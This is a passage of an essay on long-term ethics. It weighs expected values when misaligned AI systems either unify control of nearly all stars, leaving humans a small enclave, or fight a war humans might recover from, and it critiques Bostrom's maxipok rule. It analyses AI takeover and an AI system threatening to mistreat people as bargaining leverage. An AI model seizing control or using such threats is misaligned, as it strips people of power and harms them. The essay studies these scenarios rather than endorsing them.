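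MacAskill and Moorhouse also show that a limit on value may make a good future harder to achieve. If a theory adds up good and bad things separately and limits both totals, the good total soon reaches its limit, but a small amount of suffering can still do great harm. On their figures, even if good lives fill almost all of the accessible universe, devoting one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things could leave the future with less than half the achievable value. In the enclave case, AI systems control 99.99 per cent of the stars, so even a little suffering in their territory could make d negative. At d = −10 per cent, conflict would have a higher expected value than unification, and immediate extinction would be better than either.

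The last possible reason is that the best uses of resources may be far better than almost all other likely uses, perhaps more than a thousand times better. MacAskill and Assadi call the best use "valorium". In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the stimuli that cause them. People also probably wouldn't trade ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of neutral experience. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

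How this affects d depends on who would make the best use of resources. If a flourishing civilization would and an enclave with 0.01 per cent of the stars would not, d is below one in ten million. If both would use their resources equally well, d is again 0.01 per cent. But if only the enclave would make the best use of its resources, it could produce at least a tenth as much value as a flourishing civilization with all the stars, and unification would be better.

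### Shares of the future

MacAskill and Assadi think dividing resources among groups weakens all three arguments for Dichotomy. Even if only the very best uses of resources matter, one group might pursue them while others do not. The value of the future could then be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly the maximum, depending on how much that group controls.

This fits disempowered survival well. The survivors might have one planet or 40 per cent of the stars, and d is an average over these cases. If survivors got 40 per cent of the stars in 15 per cent of cases and almost nothing in the rest, d would be about 6 per cent, just enough to favour unification.

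Better terms for people living under AI rule could therefore be worth a great deal. If value is proportional to resources, raising the survivors' average share under the unified order from almost nothing to 1 per cent would increase expected value by 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. This is the same gain as raising the chance of flourishing by 0.7 percentage points, but it doesn't affect the score on either reading of maxipok.

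One reader of MacAskill and Assadi's summary objected that dividing space among vast numbers of groups might support Dichotomy. The groups' successes and failures could average out, so that most futures would have a similar total value and the main task would be to avoid extinction before the division. This is plausible for thousands of independent groups, but it is less relevant when a single order holds nearly everything and people hold the rest, because the total then depends heavily on that order's goals.

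The survivors' share may also be worth different amounts in the two futures. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which also published *Better Futures*, warns that bargaining between groups with different values creates opportunities for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does. An AI system could likewise threaten to mistreat people if a rival system cared about them even slightly. Suppose this made disempowered survival worthless after a conflict, but under a unified order it was still worth 4 per cent as much as flourishing. Unification would then have the higher expected value, 0.029 against 0.02, although 4 per cent is below the original break-even value.

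Uncertainty about Dichotomy also tends to produce middling expected values. Someone might assign a 90 per cent chance to disempowered survival being worthless and a 10 per cent chance to its being as good as flourishing. The expected value of d is then 10 per cent, and unification is better, although neither possibility involves a middling future.

### How good would a recovered civilization be?

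The case for conflict also assumes that people who recover from an AI war, regain control and rebuild an advanced civilization will then flourish. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to doubt this in "No Easy Eutopia", where they argue that only a narrow range of futures would contain most of the value that humanity could achieve. A rich, free and peaceful civilization might still treat conscious digital minds as property, adopt a mistaken theory of what makes a life go well, or let whoever reaches a galaxy first claim it. Its citizens might be content and not notice that anything was missing.

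MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the value of the future averages only about 0.03, because one very low factor makes the whole product low even if the other four are high.

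People can sometimes hit a narrow target by aiming for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers build aircraft because they set out to. People might similarly work out what is valuable and aim for it, or compromise with others who have done so. According to Forethought, after considering these possibilities MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from below 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent.

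Suppose that people would achieve 7.5 per cent of the best feasible future on average, whether they regained control after a war or got a large share under the unified order. On a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, the gain from choosing conflict would fall from 0.019 to about 0.0014, and the break-even value of disempowered survival would fall from 5.4 to 0.4 per cent.

This alone doesn't favour unification. People in an enclave would probably make the same mistakes with their few stars, so the value of disempowered survival would fall in proportion. But AI systems that cared enough about people to spare them might also do something worthwhile with the remaining stars. Suppose that produced 1 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Because people would probably waste most of their own opportunities, this would be about 13 per cent of the value of the typical future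 under human control, well above the break-even value.

There is also reason to expect a civilization that has been through an AI war to flourish less than usual. MacAskill notes that worlds that only narrowly avoid catastrophe are more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in the long run. The survivors of an AI war might be more cautious about AI than people are today, but that wouldn't necessarily help them treat digital minds well or divide the galaxies wisely. If flourishing after a war were worth only half as much as flourishing under a unified order, the break-even value of d would fall from 5.4 to 2.6 per cent.

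The forum essay *Beyond Maxipok* gives an argument more favourable to conflict. It suggests that great futures almost always come from a decision-making process that reliably makes good choices, that futures without one are mostly worth little in comparison, and that divided futures are possible but fairly unlikely. This is close to Dichotomy, but the essay still proposes making "good reflective governance" more likely as a second aim alongside maxipok.

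A unified, misaligned AI order could permanently prevent good reflective governance. According to the essay, a "thoughtful paperclipper", an AI that reflects carefully but only on how to make more paperclips, could be as stable as a good government. War at least leaves the outcome open, but this is a reason to prefer war only if the survivors could realistically create such governance.

### When a rule of thumb is good enough

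A defender of maxipok doesn't have to believe Dichotomy. Another reader of MacAskill and Assadi's summary argued that calling maxipok false is a category mistake. Every heuristic sometimes gives the wrong answer, so maxipok should be judged by how often it guides people well compared with other rules. Critics have to show that people have a practical way to find better actions, not only that better actions exist. A third reader added that maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree about which values or institutions should become permanent.

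Bostrom has defended the rule in a similar way. Beckstead (2013) argued in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that existential catastrophes are only one kind of lasting change to the world's development. Smaller changes in values, norms or political systems might also last, and it doesn't follow from the vast size of the future that preventing catastrophes is the most effective way to improve it. In a reply that Beckstead published with the post, Bostrom observed that one can keep weakening a principle until it becomes "maximize expected good", which is more likely to be correct but gives no practical guidance.

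Bostrom conceded that the concept of existential risk is less useful when many futures are roughly equally plausible and their value varies continuously. People would then need "a more complicated calculation".

The choice between AI futures seems to call for that calculation, because disempowered survival is far likelier than flourishing in both futures and so is not a rare borderline case. The calculation requires only one more number than maxipok does, the value of disempowered survival, and anyone who decides whether that outcome is OK has to form some idea of its value anyway. A defender of maxipok could object that estimates of this value are unreliable and easy to bias towards a preferred conclusion. Deciding whether to call disempowered survival a catastrophe has the same problem, and that decision alone can reverse maxipok's recommendation.

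MacAskill and Assadi instead propose that people "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". This gives a reason to prevent a unified AI order and, if that fails, to seek better terms for people under it. But it doesn't settle how great a risk of extinction people should accept to prevent the order, so they would still have to compare the expected value of the two futures.

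On the flourishing reading, maxipok is a poor guide to choosing between the two AI futures, but it is more useful when people have a third option that avoids both. Suppose that delaying advanced AI would give humanity an even chance of flourishing or extinction. On the flourishing reading, the rule recommends delay, which also has the higher expected value unless disempowered survival is worth more than about 71 per cent as much as flourishing. On the survival reading, the rule recommends the unified order, because it offers a 70.1 per cent chance of survival and delay offers only 50 per cent. That recommendation stays the same even if d is only 1 per cent, when delay has more than sixty times the expected value of the unified order.
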